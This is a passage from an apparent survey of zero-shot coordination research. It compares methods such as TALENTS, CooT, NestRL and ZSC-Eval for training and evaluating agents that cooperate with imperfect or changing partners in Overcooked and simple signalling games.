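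*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* compares ordinary self-play with fictitious co-play, which varies the partner, and cross-environment cooperation, which varies the kitchen. In Coordination Ring, their average cross-play scores were 41, 166 and 175, respectively. The scores were 32, 107 and 52 in Counter Circuit, and 10, 140 and 81 in Forced Coordination. Varying the kitchen improved on self-play in all three layouts, but it beat varying the partner only in Coordination Ring.

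The comparison is harder for cross-environment cooperation, which spreads its training over many layouts, because the partner-based agents trained on the same kitchen they were tested in. Cross-environment cooperation also used 3 billion training steps, compared with 30 million for fictitious co-play. It needs a simulator that can produce new layouts, which is easy for a grid of counters and much harder for a card game with fixed rules. With such a simulator, a designer can vary both the kitchens and the partners.

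However, a new layout does not introduce a new kind of mistake. An agent that always trains with a competent copy of itself will see its partner walk around many different counters but will rarely see it forget the soup.

### Which human faults the partners represent

The trials used different kitchens, participants and versions of the older methods, so their scores can't be used to rank the six methods. It is more useful to compare the kinds of imperfection each method puts into training.

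| Method | Source of the flaws | Closest human fault | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | Unfinished training | Low skill, unfamiliar conventions | 114 |
| E3T | Random actions | Accidental slips | 20 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | Private rewards | Lasting preferences and biases | 60 |
| State blocking | Penalised situations | Habitual detours | 40 |
| GAMMA | Whatever the recorded games contain | Mixtures of recorded styles | 80 |
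| GOAT | The agent's current weaknesses | Unfamiliar but competent play | 40 |

Most of these partners can see everything and act on it immediately. None of the methods is designed to simulate a cook who misses a finished soup because they are watching the other pot, or who forgets what the agent did a few seconds ago. A random action may produce the same move, but it gives the agent no way to learn when such lapses are likely.

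The larger omission is that training partners rarely change during play. Partners in fictitious co-play are frozen, hidden-utility partners keep the same preference throughout, and GAMMA draws one $z$ for the whole game. GAMMA's decoder reads the game so far, so it could reproduce a change of strategy if the recorded games contained enough examples, but games between agents that have finished training contain no learning. People do learn, and Liang and colleagues found that their participants' scores rose over successive rounds. About half of those participants described themselves as novices at Overcooked.

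### What robustness costs with a skilled partner

An agent prepared for weak partners may hold back with a strong one. The state-blocking study measured this indirectly by pairing each agent with a copy of itself. The table gives average scores in two of the kitchens.

| Method | Counter Circuit, self-play | Counter Circuit, cross-play | Coordination Ring, self-play | Coordination Ring, cross-play |
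|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 158 | 32 | 287 | 41 |
| Fictitious co-play | 103 | 107 | 159 | 166 |
| MEP | 87 | 83 | 142 | 143 |
| E3T | 121 | 38 | 181 | 98 |
| GAMMA | 66 | 74 | 143 | 142 |
| Cross-environment cooperation | 82 | 52 | 203 | 175 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 | 333 | 316 |

When paired with copies of themselves, agents trained with the five older robust methods all scored lower than agents trained with ordinary self-play. The same was true in the other two kitchens in the paper's main table. In Counter Circuit, for example, fictitious co-play scored about a third lower than self-play in this test, but its cross-play score was more than three times as high. The loss in score would be smaller for a team of one agent and one expert, because both players in the test are cautious.

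Agents trained with state blocking scored higher than ordinary self-play agents even when paired with copies of themselves, so training with imperfect partners need not lower that score. An agent trained by self-play can get stuck in a mediocre routine, and unusual partners may lead it to try better ones. That would explain the result in Counter Circuit, where passing onions across the counter is hard to discover.

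The best evidence from human participants comes from Distant Tomato, where onion soup is the stronger strategy. With participants who preferred onions, the hidden-utility agent averaged 340.3 points and fictitious co-play 343.65, a difference of 1%. The hidden-utility agent's extra practice with tomato lovers had barely lowered its score. An agent there can see which ingredient its partner is carrying and adapt.

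The loss is larger when the agent has to commit to a strategy before it can tell how skilled its partner is. Suppose that waiting for passed onions earns 10 points with an expert and 2 with a novice, while carrying the onions earns 6 with either. If experts make up less than half of its training partners, an agent that can't tell them apart scores highest on average by always carrying, but it loses 4 points every time it meets an expert. An agent that could recognise an expert from the first few moves would lose much less.

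## How does an agent adapt to its partner during play?

An agent knows nothing specific about a new human partner, no matter how varied its training partners were. It can use the partner's moves as evidence to adapt during play. For example, it can stop acting cautiously with someone who turns out to share its conventions, or stop waiting for help that never comes. It also has to discard old evidence when the partner changes.

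### When it pays to stop playing safe

The cat-or-dog game is a simple test of when to leave a grounded policy. Alice can give up 5 points to show Bob the pet, or she can signal with the light without losing points and hope he understands what she means. The calculation below is an illustration using Hu and colleagues' payoffs, not one of their results.

Suppose that Bob always guesses, and that he reads the light by Alice's code with probability $p$ and by the opposite code otherwise. Signalling then earns, on average,

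$$10p-10(1-p)=10(2p-1).$$

Showing Bob the pet earns a sure 5, so signalling pays only if $p$ is above 0.75.

Now suppose Bob names the wrong pet with probability $\varepsilon$, whether he is looking at the pet or reading the light. Showing him the pet earns $10(1-2\varepsilon)-5$, and signalling earns $10(1-2\varepsilon)(2p-1)$. Alice can also end the game for 1 point.

| Bob's error rate | Showing the pet earns | Signalling earns if the codes match | Signalling pays if $p$ is above |
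|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 3 | 8 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 1 | 6 | 0.58 |
| 30% | −1 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 40% | −3 | 2 | 0.75 |

As Bob's error rate rises, signalling at first becomes more attractive, because Alice gives up 5 points to show him the pet whether or not he then guesses correctly. At a 20% error rate, showing him the pet earns no more than ending the game at once. Above that rate, ending the game becomes the safe choice, and the threshold for signalling rises again. The grounded policy of showing the pet is therefore not always the cautious one with a poor partner.

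These thresholds assume a single game in which only the average score matters. They also assume that Bob makes as many mistakes with the light as with the pet in front of him. If he found the code harder, Alice would need to be surer that he shared it.

In a series of games, Alice can find out which code Bob uses only by trying one, since she learns nothing about how he reads the light by making the safe choice of showing him the pet. If Bob makes no mistakes and keeps to his code, one trial signal is enough for her to learn it, whether the signal succeeds or fails. If $p$ starts at 0.5, she earns 0 on average instead of 5 in the trial game, then 10 instead of 5 in every later game. The trial therefore breaks even over two games and gives a higher total over three or more.

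### Identifying the partner's type

The standard way to estimate something like $p$ is to keep a list of partner types, each with its own policy $\pi_k$ and a weight $w_k$ for how probable it is. When the partner takes action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

$$w_k\leftarrow\frac{w_k\,\pi_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_j w_j\,\pi_j(a\mid s)}.$$

The agent can then play the best response to the most probable type, or choose the action that does best on average over all the types. Responding only to the most probable type goes wrong when the stakes are uneven. At $p=0.6$, the matching code is more probable, but signalling to an error-free Bob earns only 2 points on average, compared with 5 for showing him the pet.

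An agent trained with a varied population could learn to do all this by itself, but Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that it often doesn't. Learning several strategies, and when to use each, is harder than learning one compromise that earns a reasonable score with every partner, so training tends to stop at the compromise.

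A signalling game of 16 rounds illustrates this. In each round, one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. The other player either guesses the number or passes, and then sees the answer. A right guess gains a point, a wrong guess loses one, and a pass scores 0. There are 24 possible one-to-one codes. If the signaller sticks to one of them, the game is easy for a guesser who keeps track of the answers. Even one who passes until certain of each signal's meaning will pass at most three times, because the fourth meaning follows by elimination. Yet an agent trained with a whole pool of signallers fell behind as the pool grew, while a method that picked a ready-made guesser to suit the signaller kept up.

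That method is called TBS, for Theory of Mind-based Best Response Selection. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and intend. For Overcooked, the researchers prepared the agent in three stages:

1. They trained ten pairs of cooks with randomly altered rewards, then grouped pairs whose members also cooperated well across pairs. An algorithm chose the number of groups, which was three in one large kitchen.
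2. They trained a specialist as a best response to each group.
3. They trained one network per group to predict the partner's next purposeful action, such as taking an onion from the pile, and a general network to do the same for all the groups together.

The agent compares each group's predictions with the general network's and adds up the differences since the start of the game. It then uses the specialist whose group has the smallest total.

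With partners held out from training, TBS matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. In Counter Circuit, both methods improved as the training pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, but TBS improved more. A comparison method that used Bayesian updates to choose a specialist picked the ideal action more often than TBS did but had a lower average score, possibly because some moves matter far more than others.

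The training labels don't account for two of the human faults that matter most here: changing one's mind on the way and doing one thing while intending another. Each step is labeled with the partner's next purposeful action, so if a cook sets out for an onion but turns back for a dish, the whole walk is labeled "dish". Ni and colleagues note that this method assumes partners never do either.

The tests also involved no people, only programs that each kept one strategy throughout. When the researchers based the choice of specialist on only the most recent steps, scores generally rose as the window grew towards the full 400 steps. Ignoring earlier steps could hardly have helped with partners that never changed, but the researchers point out that a short window would suit someone who switches strategy.

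### Learning a preference from corrections

A list of types is little help with a partner who resembles none of them. The agent could instead continue training with the new partner, but this is slow. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining can take thousands or even millions of games, citing Nekoei and colleagues' Hanabi study of few-shot coordination. In their own Overcooked experiment, Wang, Chuang and colleagues started with an agent trained by hidden-utility self-play, whose training partners have private preferences. They continued training it during 50 games with each new partner, and its average score across five kitchens rose only from 56.2 to 56.3.

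Retraining is faster if the agent changes only a small part of itself. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated household task, such as loading a dishwasher. The person picks an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if they wanted it elsewhere. The robot must learn where that person wants things.

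Their agent keeps a table of scores $\theta(o,l)$ for putting object $o$ in location $l$. If it chooses location $l_r$ and the person moves the object to $l_c$, the agent makes two changes:

$$\theta(o,l_r)\leftarrow\theta(o,l_r)-\eta,\qquad \theta(o,l_c)\leftarrow\theta(o,l_c)+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. A large neural network, trained on 1,000 simulated preferences, supplies the starting scores after reading the recent history. In the hardest version, with 25 objects and 25 locations, the network put 41% of objects in the right place before any such adjustments. A simple linear model trained on the same data managed 29%.

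Each correction in that version takes roughly 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million to retrain the whole network. When preferences stayed the same, the corrections achieved similar accuracy to retraining.

The researchers also replaced each simulated person's preference after 10 of 20 episodes. Every method then performed worse, but theirs declined the least. In the hardest version, it recovered more slowly than the retrained network. Newman and colleagues think the retrained network, which is larger, made better use of the accumulating data. Their method may also have recovered more slowly because a correction to one object leaves the scores of the other 24 unchanged.

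A partner who corrects the agent gives it unusually clear evidence by showing which action they would have preferred. An Overcooked partner never does this. The method treats every correction as deliberate, so an absent-minded one would shift the scores as much as a considered one. The researchers have not tested it with people.

### Why a long consistent run slows Bayesian belief

Retraining and type inference both work less well when their evidence is out of date. In the earlier example, a cook has a habit of fetching either a dish or an onion 90% of the time. If an agent starts out 90% sure of the dish habit and then sees the cook fetch ten onions, its odds become $9^9$, or about 387 million to one, in favour of the onion habit.

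If the cook now switches to dishes for good, each dish divides those odds by nine, so the agent needs nine dishes to return to even odds. After 100 onions, it would need 99 dishes. Bayes' rule gives the right answer for which habit the cook has had all along, but the agent needs to identify the cook's current habit.

Fixed-share updating answers that question by adding a second step. Let $\ell_k$ be the loss of type $k$, which is large when that type gave the partner's action a low probability. With $K$ types,

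$$\tilde w_k=\frac{w_k e^{-\eta\ell_k}}{\sum_j w_j e^{-\eta\ell_j}},\qquad w_k\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

If $\eta=1$ and $\ell_k=-\ln\pi_k(a\mid s)$, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step takes a share $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among the types, so no weight can fall below $\alpha/K$. This amounts to assuming that the partner redraws its type at random with probability $\alpha$ at every step.

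The table shows the agent's belief in the dish habit after the same ten onions, with $\eta=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$.

| Dishes seen since the change | Bayes' rule | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.001% | 6% |
| 1 | below 0.001% | 36% |
| 2 | below 0.001% | 80% |
| 3 | below 0.001% | 93% |
| 9 | 50% | 94% |

With fixed share, the length of the earlier run hardly matters because the belief in the onion habit levels off at 94%. The result would be the same after 100 onions.

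The drawback is that the agent overreacts to slips. If the cook fetches a dish by mistake, the agent's belief in the dish habit jumps from 6% to 36%. It falls back to about 10% when the cook next fetches an onion, but an agent that changed jobs at once could already have got in the way. A small $\alpha$ suits a partner who slips often and seldom changes plans, and a larger one suits the opposite kind, but the agent can't know in advance which it has.

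### TALENTS

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) applies fixed share to a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. Its method, TALENTS, starts like GAMMA, with a variational autoencoder that summarises simulated agents' styles of play, here in eight numbers. TALENTS then groups the styles into clusters (11 in one kitchen) and trains one agent with partners generated from every cluster. During training, the agent is given its partner's cluster and learns to favour different actions for each one.

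The agent has to work out for itself which cluster a new partner belongs to. It starts with equal weights on all clusters and plays as though the partner belonged to the one with the highest weight. After each step of play, it calculates each cluster's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the cluster assigned to the partner's actual action. It then updates the weights using both steps of the fixed-share rule.

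The settings are $\alpha=0.4$ and $\eta=0.2$. The first implies that partners redraw their strategy on 40% of steps, which is unrealistic, but its practical effect is to give the agent a very short memory. Without new evidence, any difference between the weights would shrink by 40% at each step, leaving about 8% after five. The low $\eta$ compensates by making each observation count for less. With the two cooks above, belief in the onion habit would never settle above about 65%, but two dishes would still be enough to change the leading type. TALENTS therefore responds more to what the partner is doing now than to any lasting style.

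To test the value of sharing, the researchers compared TALENTS with a version that omits that step. They switched the partner halfway through each game. The version without sharing failed to update its belief to the new partner and earned less in the second half.

Fixed share also comes with a theoretical guarantee. Compare the agent's total loss over $T$ steps with that of the best sequence of types chosen in hindsight, using at most $m$ types in turn. With a well-chosen $\alpha$, the difference is at most of the order of

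$$\sqrt{T\left(m\ln K+m\ln\frac{T}{m}\right)},$$

which grows more slowly than the game does if $m$ stays fixed. The losses here measure how well the agent predicts its partner, however, so the guarantee does not extend to the number of meals served.

When paired with 12 simulated partners held out from training, TALENTS outscored GAMMA and an ordinary best response to the population in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, Forced Coordination, the ordinary best response outscored TALENTS. The paper attributes this to weak partners, which leave the agent with little reward to learn from in that kitchen and which the training schedule then selects more often.

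In a smaller comparison, TALENTS averaged 606 points. E3T, which trains with a noisy copy of itself and keeps no list of partner types, averaged 549. GAMMA scored 374, and PACE, which rewards an agent during training for actions that help it identify its partner, scored 313. The paper suggests that PACE needs several games to form an estimate of its partner and had only one.

The researchers recruited 119 people online for the human trial. Each played a four-minute round with TALENTS, GAMMA and the ordinary best response, in one of three kitchens. After removing games by inactive participants, the researchers found that TALENTS scored significantly higher than both other agents (p < .05 for each comparison). The degrees of freedom in the reported test imply that about 86 people remained, so the trial provides the least evidence about the partners who behaved most oddly, as did Carroll and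 colleagues' original trial.

The trial also did not test the version of TALENTS without sharing, so the agent's advantage with people might come from its cluster-specific training, even if nobody changed strategy during a round.

### CooT

The Coordination Transformer (CooT) replaces the explicit list of types with a record of past games. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, reads the last five games with the current partner and predicts what the best response to that partner would do next. Wang and colleagues trained it with 36 biased partners from hidden-utility self-play, each with a best response trained for it. The network's weights stay fixed during play, so it adapts only through the record, where each finished game replaces the oldest one.

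In tests, CooT played 50 consecutive games with each of 10 to 15 unseen partners per kitchen, starting from an empty record. The clone in the table imitates the trained best responses, not people.

| Kitchen | Clone | Hidden-utility self-play | PACE | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 108.8 | 134.0 | 124.1 | 129.5 |
| Bothway Coordination | 99.0 | 55.0 | 14.9 | 101.9 |
| Coordination Ring | 26.2 | 41.1 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
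| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 9.0 | 29.4 | 4.4 | 46.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 10.8 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 28.3 |

CooT's clearest gain came in the kitchen with several recipes, where an agent has the most to learn from watching its partner. On average across the kitchens, CooT improved over the first 15 games and then levelled off. It earned 57% of what a best response trained for the same partner would have earned, so a large gap remained even after 50 games.

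Performance rose as the researchers extended the record to five games and fell beyond that, which they attribute to outdated information. Fixing the record's length therefore limits the influence of old information, much as $\alpha$ does in fixed share.

In the partner-switch test, CooT played several games in Coordination Ring with one biased partner and then met another without warning. One partner disliked standing still, one liked it, and one avoided picking up dishes. CooT needed an average of 3.67 games to reach the score it normally earned with the new partner. The counts for the six possible switches were 6, 5, 6, 2, 2 and 1.

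The record holds five games, so by the sixth game after a switch it contains nothing about the old partner. Two of the six recoveries took exactly that long, as expected if CooT adapted only once the old games had dropped out. The other four were faster, so the network can sometimes give more weight to recent games. Recovery still takes whole games, and the test did not cover a partner who changes plan halfway through one.

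In a human trial, 36 people each played eight consecutive rounds of Coordination Ring with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points, MEP 53.0, the clone 51.0 and hidden-utility self-play 40.5. The error ranges for CooT and MEP overlap, and Wang and colleagues report no significance test in their main results. People could also learn an agent's habits over eight rounds, so the averages cannot separate the person's adaptation from the agent's.

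### Starting points

The cat-or-dog calculation suggests that an agent could play a grounded policy until its belief in a shared convention passes the threshold, but TBS, TALENTS and CooT don't do this. TBS begins each game with a specialist chosen at random. TALENTS acts on one cluster at the first step, though it has no reason yet to prefer that cluster. CooT plays its first game from an empty record, and the paper suggests that filling the record with games from similar partners might reduce the early losses. None of the three methods restricts what the agent may assume about its partner or how far it may depart from human play.

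Newman and colleagues' robot starts from what is typical of a simulated population. This resembles an anchor policy, but no penalty keeps the robot there once it receives corrections. An off-belief agent would be an obvious starting point for TBS or TALENTS in a game with hidden information. Either method could add it to its list of policies and use it while no partner type is clearly the most likely.

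### Partners who adapt in return

All the methods above treat the partner's behaviour as something to discover, even if it sometimes changes. But people also change their behaviour in response to the agent. Suppose Alice signals with a light, Bob misreads it, and each decides to use the other's code. They will fail again in the next game, and will keep failing if they both keep reacting this way.

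*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games. Loftin and Oliehoek also suggested giving the players an order, so that one reasons about how the other adapts. NestRL builds that order into training.

Its main test is an Overcooked kitchen with three recipes. Each recipe needs one ingredient from either side of the kitchen, so the cooks must settle on the same one without talking. Training has three levels:

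- **Level 0** consists of hand-designed cooks with fixed behaviour, who pay no attention to their partner.
- **Level 1** trains with several level-0 cooks and has to work out which recipe each of them is making.
- **Level 2**, the final agent, trains with several level-1 cooks, who are already watching it for clues.

Each level is frozen before the next is trained. This method resembles k-level reasoning in Hanabi, but the lower-level partners adapt during play, so the final agent learns how its actions influence them.

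Level-1 agents learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of games. Level-2 agents learned to go first, which they did in 79.6% of games, and their partners usually followed. In a variant where each partner can make only some of the recipes, level-2 agents learned to test their partner by picking up one ingredient and watching what the partner did. A partner who could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for a partner who could not. When the ingredient was wrong, the agent switched in 61% of games to a recipe the partner could make. Only 21% of the games in which it switched succeeded, but none did when it failed to switch.

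NestRL is the closest of these methods to a restricted start, because its bottom level contains no private signals. Biswas and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, higher levels won't develop any either. One assumption is that a single policy can be a perfect best response to every partner in the training set. Since the agent doesn't know which partner it has, it would have to identify its partner without losing any reward. The restriction applies to the partners, whereas off-belief learning limits what the agent itself may infer.

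NestRL completed 82% of games with level-1 cooks from separate training runs. The same network trained only with level-0 cooks completed 63%, and five other adaptive methods trained that way completed between 35% and 56%. With nested training, all five improved, and three did better than NestRL, at 83%, 87% and 92%. The choice of training partners therefore mattered more than the design of the network. However, the test favours nested training, because the unseen partners are the same kind as those in training.

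The human trial provides a more independent check. Twenty-five people played two five-game rounds with NestRL and two with PACE. The pairs completed 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). The success rate rose over the five games of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, a significant difference in trend (p = .008). Some of the rise may come from people learning to follow the agent's lead, which the training was partly meant to encourage.

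In simulation, nested training raised PACE's success rate from 56% to 83%. People played with the version that had its original training, so the human result is probably better evidence about the training partners than about the two networks.

An agent that leads suits a person who is willing to follow. Biswas and colleagues modelled partners who adapt by reasoning about the agent, but they acknowledge that people sometimes adapt in other ways or irrationally. Their final agent also never trains with a cook who has already chosen a recipe and ignores everything else, because only the level 1 agent trains with such partners. A related method, ConventionPlay, trains its final agent with both fixed and adaptive partners, so it practises following as well as leading.

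## Do benchmark scores show robustness to imperfect people?

A training method can rank first or fourth depending on who plays with its agents. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ranked five methods in the Overcooked kitchen Counter Circuit, using four sets of partners. One of the methods, COLE, keeps updating its pool of training partners.

| Method | People | ZSC-Eval's partners | Human proxy | Self-play agents |
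|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MEP | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A researcher who tested only with self-play agents would have chosen COLE, which came fourth when paired with people, and would have nearly dismissed the method that people did best with.

### What each kind of partner can measure

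A self-play score measures how well an agent does the task with a partner that shares all its habits. A high cross-play score means that separate training runs produced compatible habits, but the agents may still share blind spots, as with the Hanabi agent that did well in cross-play and badly with people.

Researchers choose the flaws of scripted and biased partners, so an agent's failures with them are easy to interpret, but the results cover only those flaws. A human proxy is closer to real play and can play thousands of games. However, it blends many people's habits and omits behavior missing from its training data.

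Real people make many kinds of mistakes, but researchers can't control which ones or how often. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an agent fails in one game in a thousand, a trial of 100 games has about a 90% chance of including no failures.

### Unfamiliar positions in Overcooked

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) investigates why Overcooked agents that do well in self-play often fail in cross-play. An agent may have learned to play badly, or it may follow a different convention from its partner. It may also not have learned what to do in positions that never arise when it plays with its own copy, and this can look like a clash of conventions even when the task doesn't require conventions.

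They illustrate this with a variant of the cat-or-dog game. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is always even for one pet and odd for the other, so Bob can work out the answer whichever button she presses. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

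The researchers then trained ten Overcooked agents by ordinary self-play and ten more from varied starting positions. For the second group, they let every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started new self-play games from the saved states. They repeated this ten times during training. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself, so the agents had no chance to develop shared conventions. The second group also had no more training steps than the first.

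| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two of the five Overcooked kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already cooperated almost perfectly with partners they had not trained with. In the other three, training from varied starting positions greatly raised the cross-play score. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures come from unfamiliar positions and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for benchmarking zero-shot coordination.

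The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring, it fell only from 118 to 71. The saved states also came from games among the same ten agents that later met in cross-play. The experiment is therefore better evidence of why agents fail than of whether varied starts would prepare them for the positions people create.

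The finding is less damaging for research on imperfect partners, because a partner's mistakes also put agents in unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents in Carroll and colleagues' public demonstration and left plates on several counters in Cramped Room. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. An agent that cannot cope with misplaced plates is not robust to people, even if the failure doesn't involve a convention. But a cross-play average doesn't separate this weakness from a disagreement about who should do what.

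### What OvercookedV2 adds

The new version gives the cooks something to communicate. Each cook sees only the area around them, and the kitchen can offer several recipes. An indicator shows the current recipe, but only to a cook who stands close enough. The designer can also randomise where the cooks start. There are three new types of kitchen:

- **Grounded coordination.** One cook sees the recipe and the other prepares it. The first can pay a small cost to press a button that reveals the recipe, or can use a private signal, such as an ingredient left on a counter.
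- **Test-time protocol formation.** There is no button, but both cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. They can use this feedback to agree on signals as they play.
- **Demo cook.** There is neither a button nor feedback. The cook who knows the recipe has to show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

The table gives self-play and cross-play scores in the simpler kitchen of each type. Penalties can push a score below zero.

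| Training method | Grounded coordination | Protocol formation | Demo cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Varied starts | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Varied starts no longer come close to solving the problem in the first two kitchens, but they still help considerably in the third. Fictitious co-play has small gaps between self-play and cross-play because it scores poorly even with its own copy. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population, which may explain the low scores. A small gap is therefore not enough to show that an agent cooperates well.

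Gessler and colleagues did not include off-belief learning in this comparison. They expect it to do well in the grounded kitchens, where the agent can give up some reward to press the button, and poorly where cooks must invent signals during play.

OvercookedV2 tests conventions and communication better than the original game does, but these experiments don't test tolerance for mistakes, because the partners were trained with the same methods as the agents and had no deliberate flaws. A person might glance at the indicator and remember the wrong recipe, and an agent that had learned to trust its partner's signals completely would then cook the wrong soup.

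### Partners chosen for the responses they need

ZSC-Eval tries to make the test partners more varied than the training partners. Like hidden-utility self-play, it rewards each partner for randomly chosen events, but the partner also receives the game's ordinary reward, which discourages sabotage. Limits on the size and number of the extra rewards rule out very strange behaviour. Each partner trains alongside an agent that receives only the ordinary reward and becomes an approximate best response to that partner.

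Wang and colleagues then select a small set of partners that need different responses, because two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. For example, a cook who leaves onions everywhere and one who leaves dishes everywhere may both need a teammate who clears the counters, so testing with both would count one skill twice.

To avoid this, the researchers describe each best response as a vector $\theta_i$ that counts how often each event happens when it plays. They put the products $\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$ in a matrix $K$ and look for a set of partners that makes $\det K$ large. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity $c=\theta_1\cdot\theta_2$, this determinant is $1-c^2$. It is 1 when the two responses have nothing in common, 0.36 when their similarity is 0.8, and 0 when they are identical. The final set also includes less trained versions of the chosen partners,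 with which the best response scores about half as much.

The toolkit's measure, best-response proximity, compares the agent with what was possible with each partner:

$$\frac{J(\text{agent},\text{partner})}{J(\text{best response},\text{partner})}.$$

If an agent scores 30 with a weak partner and the best response scores 40, the ratio is 0.75. If the agent scores 120 with a strong partner and the best response scores 200, the ratio is only 0.6, although the raw score is four times as high. The ratio is useful for studying suboptimal partners because it doesn't penalize the agent for points that nobody could have earned with them.

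Wang and colleagues combine the ratios in a less suitable way. They use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Suppose the ratios with eight partners are 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The interquartile mean is 0.75, and it would stay 0.75 if the two lowest ratios were both 0.6. Dropping the extremes makes the summary more stable, but it can hide the partners with whom an agent fails.

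### How closely ZSC-Eval agrees with people

Wang and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. In Counter Circuit, ZSC-Eval's ranking matched the human ranking exactly, while the correlation with the human ranking was 0.60 for the human proxy and 0.10 for the self-play agents. In Coordination Ring, the correlation was 0.90 for both ZSC-Eval and the human proxy, and 0.70 for the self-play agents.

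This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it covers only five methods in two kitchens. ZSC-Eval's advantage over the human proxy comes entirely from the Counter Circuit kitchen. Ordinary self-play ranks last with every set of partners, so the rankings differ only in how they order the other four methods. Agreement on rankings also doesn't show that the simulated partners make the same mistakes as people.

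In the wider benchmark, methods that train with a pool of varied partners did best in most Overcooked kitchens. All the methods scored nearly the same in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even self-play did well. They differed more in the kitchens the researchers added, which required more passing of ingredients or offered several recipes. Larger training pools gave a clear benefit only in the kitchens with several recipes.

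Wang and colleagues found a similar order in a simulated football task, where three attackers face one defender and a goalkeeper. Self-play scored 0.20 and E3T 0.66. The five methods that use a pool scored between 0.75 and 0.81, but their confidence intervals overlap, so these scores don't reliably rank them.

The methods also did worse, relative to the best response, with partners whose self-play scores were above the median than with the weaker half. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because training pools contain too few different experts. An agent can therefore have more trouble with an unfamiliar expert than with a less capable partner, and an average over both would hide this.

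### Tests of a single failure

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering. Programmers write these tests to run a small piece of code on an awkward input and check the result. The researchers put an Overcooked agent in one awkward situation and checked whether it responded sensibly within a time limit. They had first tried testing with people, but human behaviour varied so much that they would have needed a huge number of games to learn anything.

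Some tests concern the state of the kitchen. For example, a finished soup may be on a counter for the agent to deliver, or the agent may start out holding the wrong object. Others depend on the partner. If the agent is blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup, it should move aside. If both are carrying the same object and the partner is better placed to use it, the agent should put its own down. In the hardest group, the partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent has to notice this and take over the partner's work.

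Each situation appears in several versions, with objects and cooks in slightly different places, because a trained network may succeed in one and fail in another. The researchers left out situations where the right response was unclear.

None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planner scored 86% on the tests of kitchen states and 95% on the tests of partners that do not require memory, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. The planner also scored 75% on the tests meant to require memory, although it had almost none, so an agent can evidently pass many of those tests without recognising what kind of partner it has.

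Starting training games from more varied positions improved the agents' test results but lowered their average reward in validation games. A researcher who looked only at average reward would have rejected this change, even though it made the agents more robust.

Knott and colleagues point out that even a perfect result wouldn't prove robustness, because nobody can list every possible failure. Their tests also stop after one response. An agent passes if it takes over from a partner who has left the keyboard, but no test checks whether it hands the work back when the partner returns.

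### The human proxy that stands still

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) reports that 58% of the actions in Overcooked's standard human dataset are "do nothing", so a human proxy cloned from this data tends to stay in one place most of the time.

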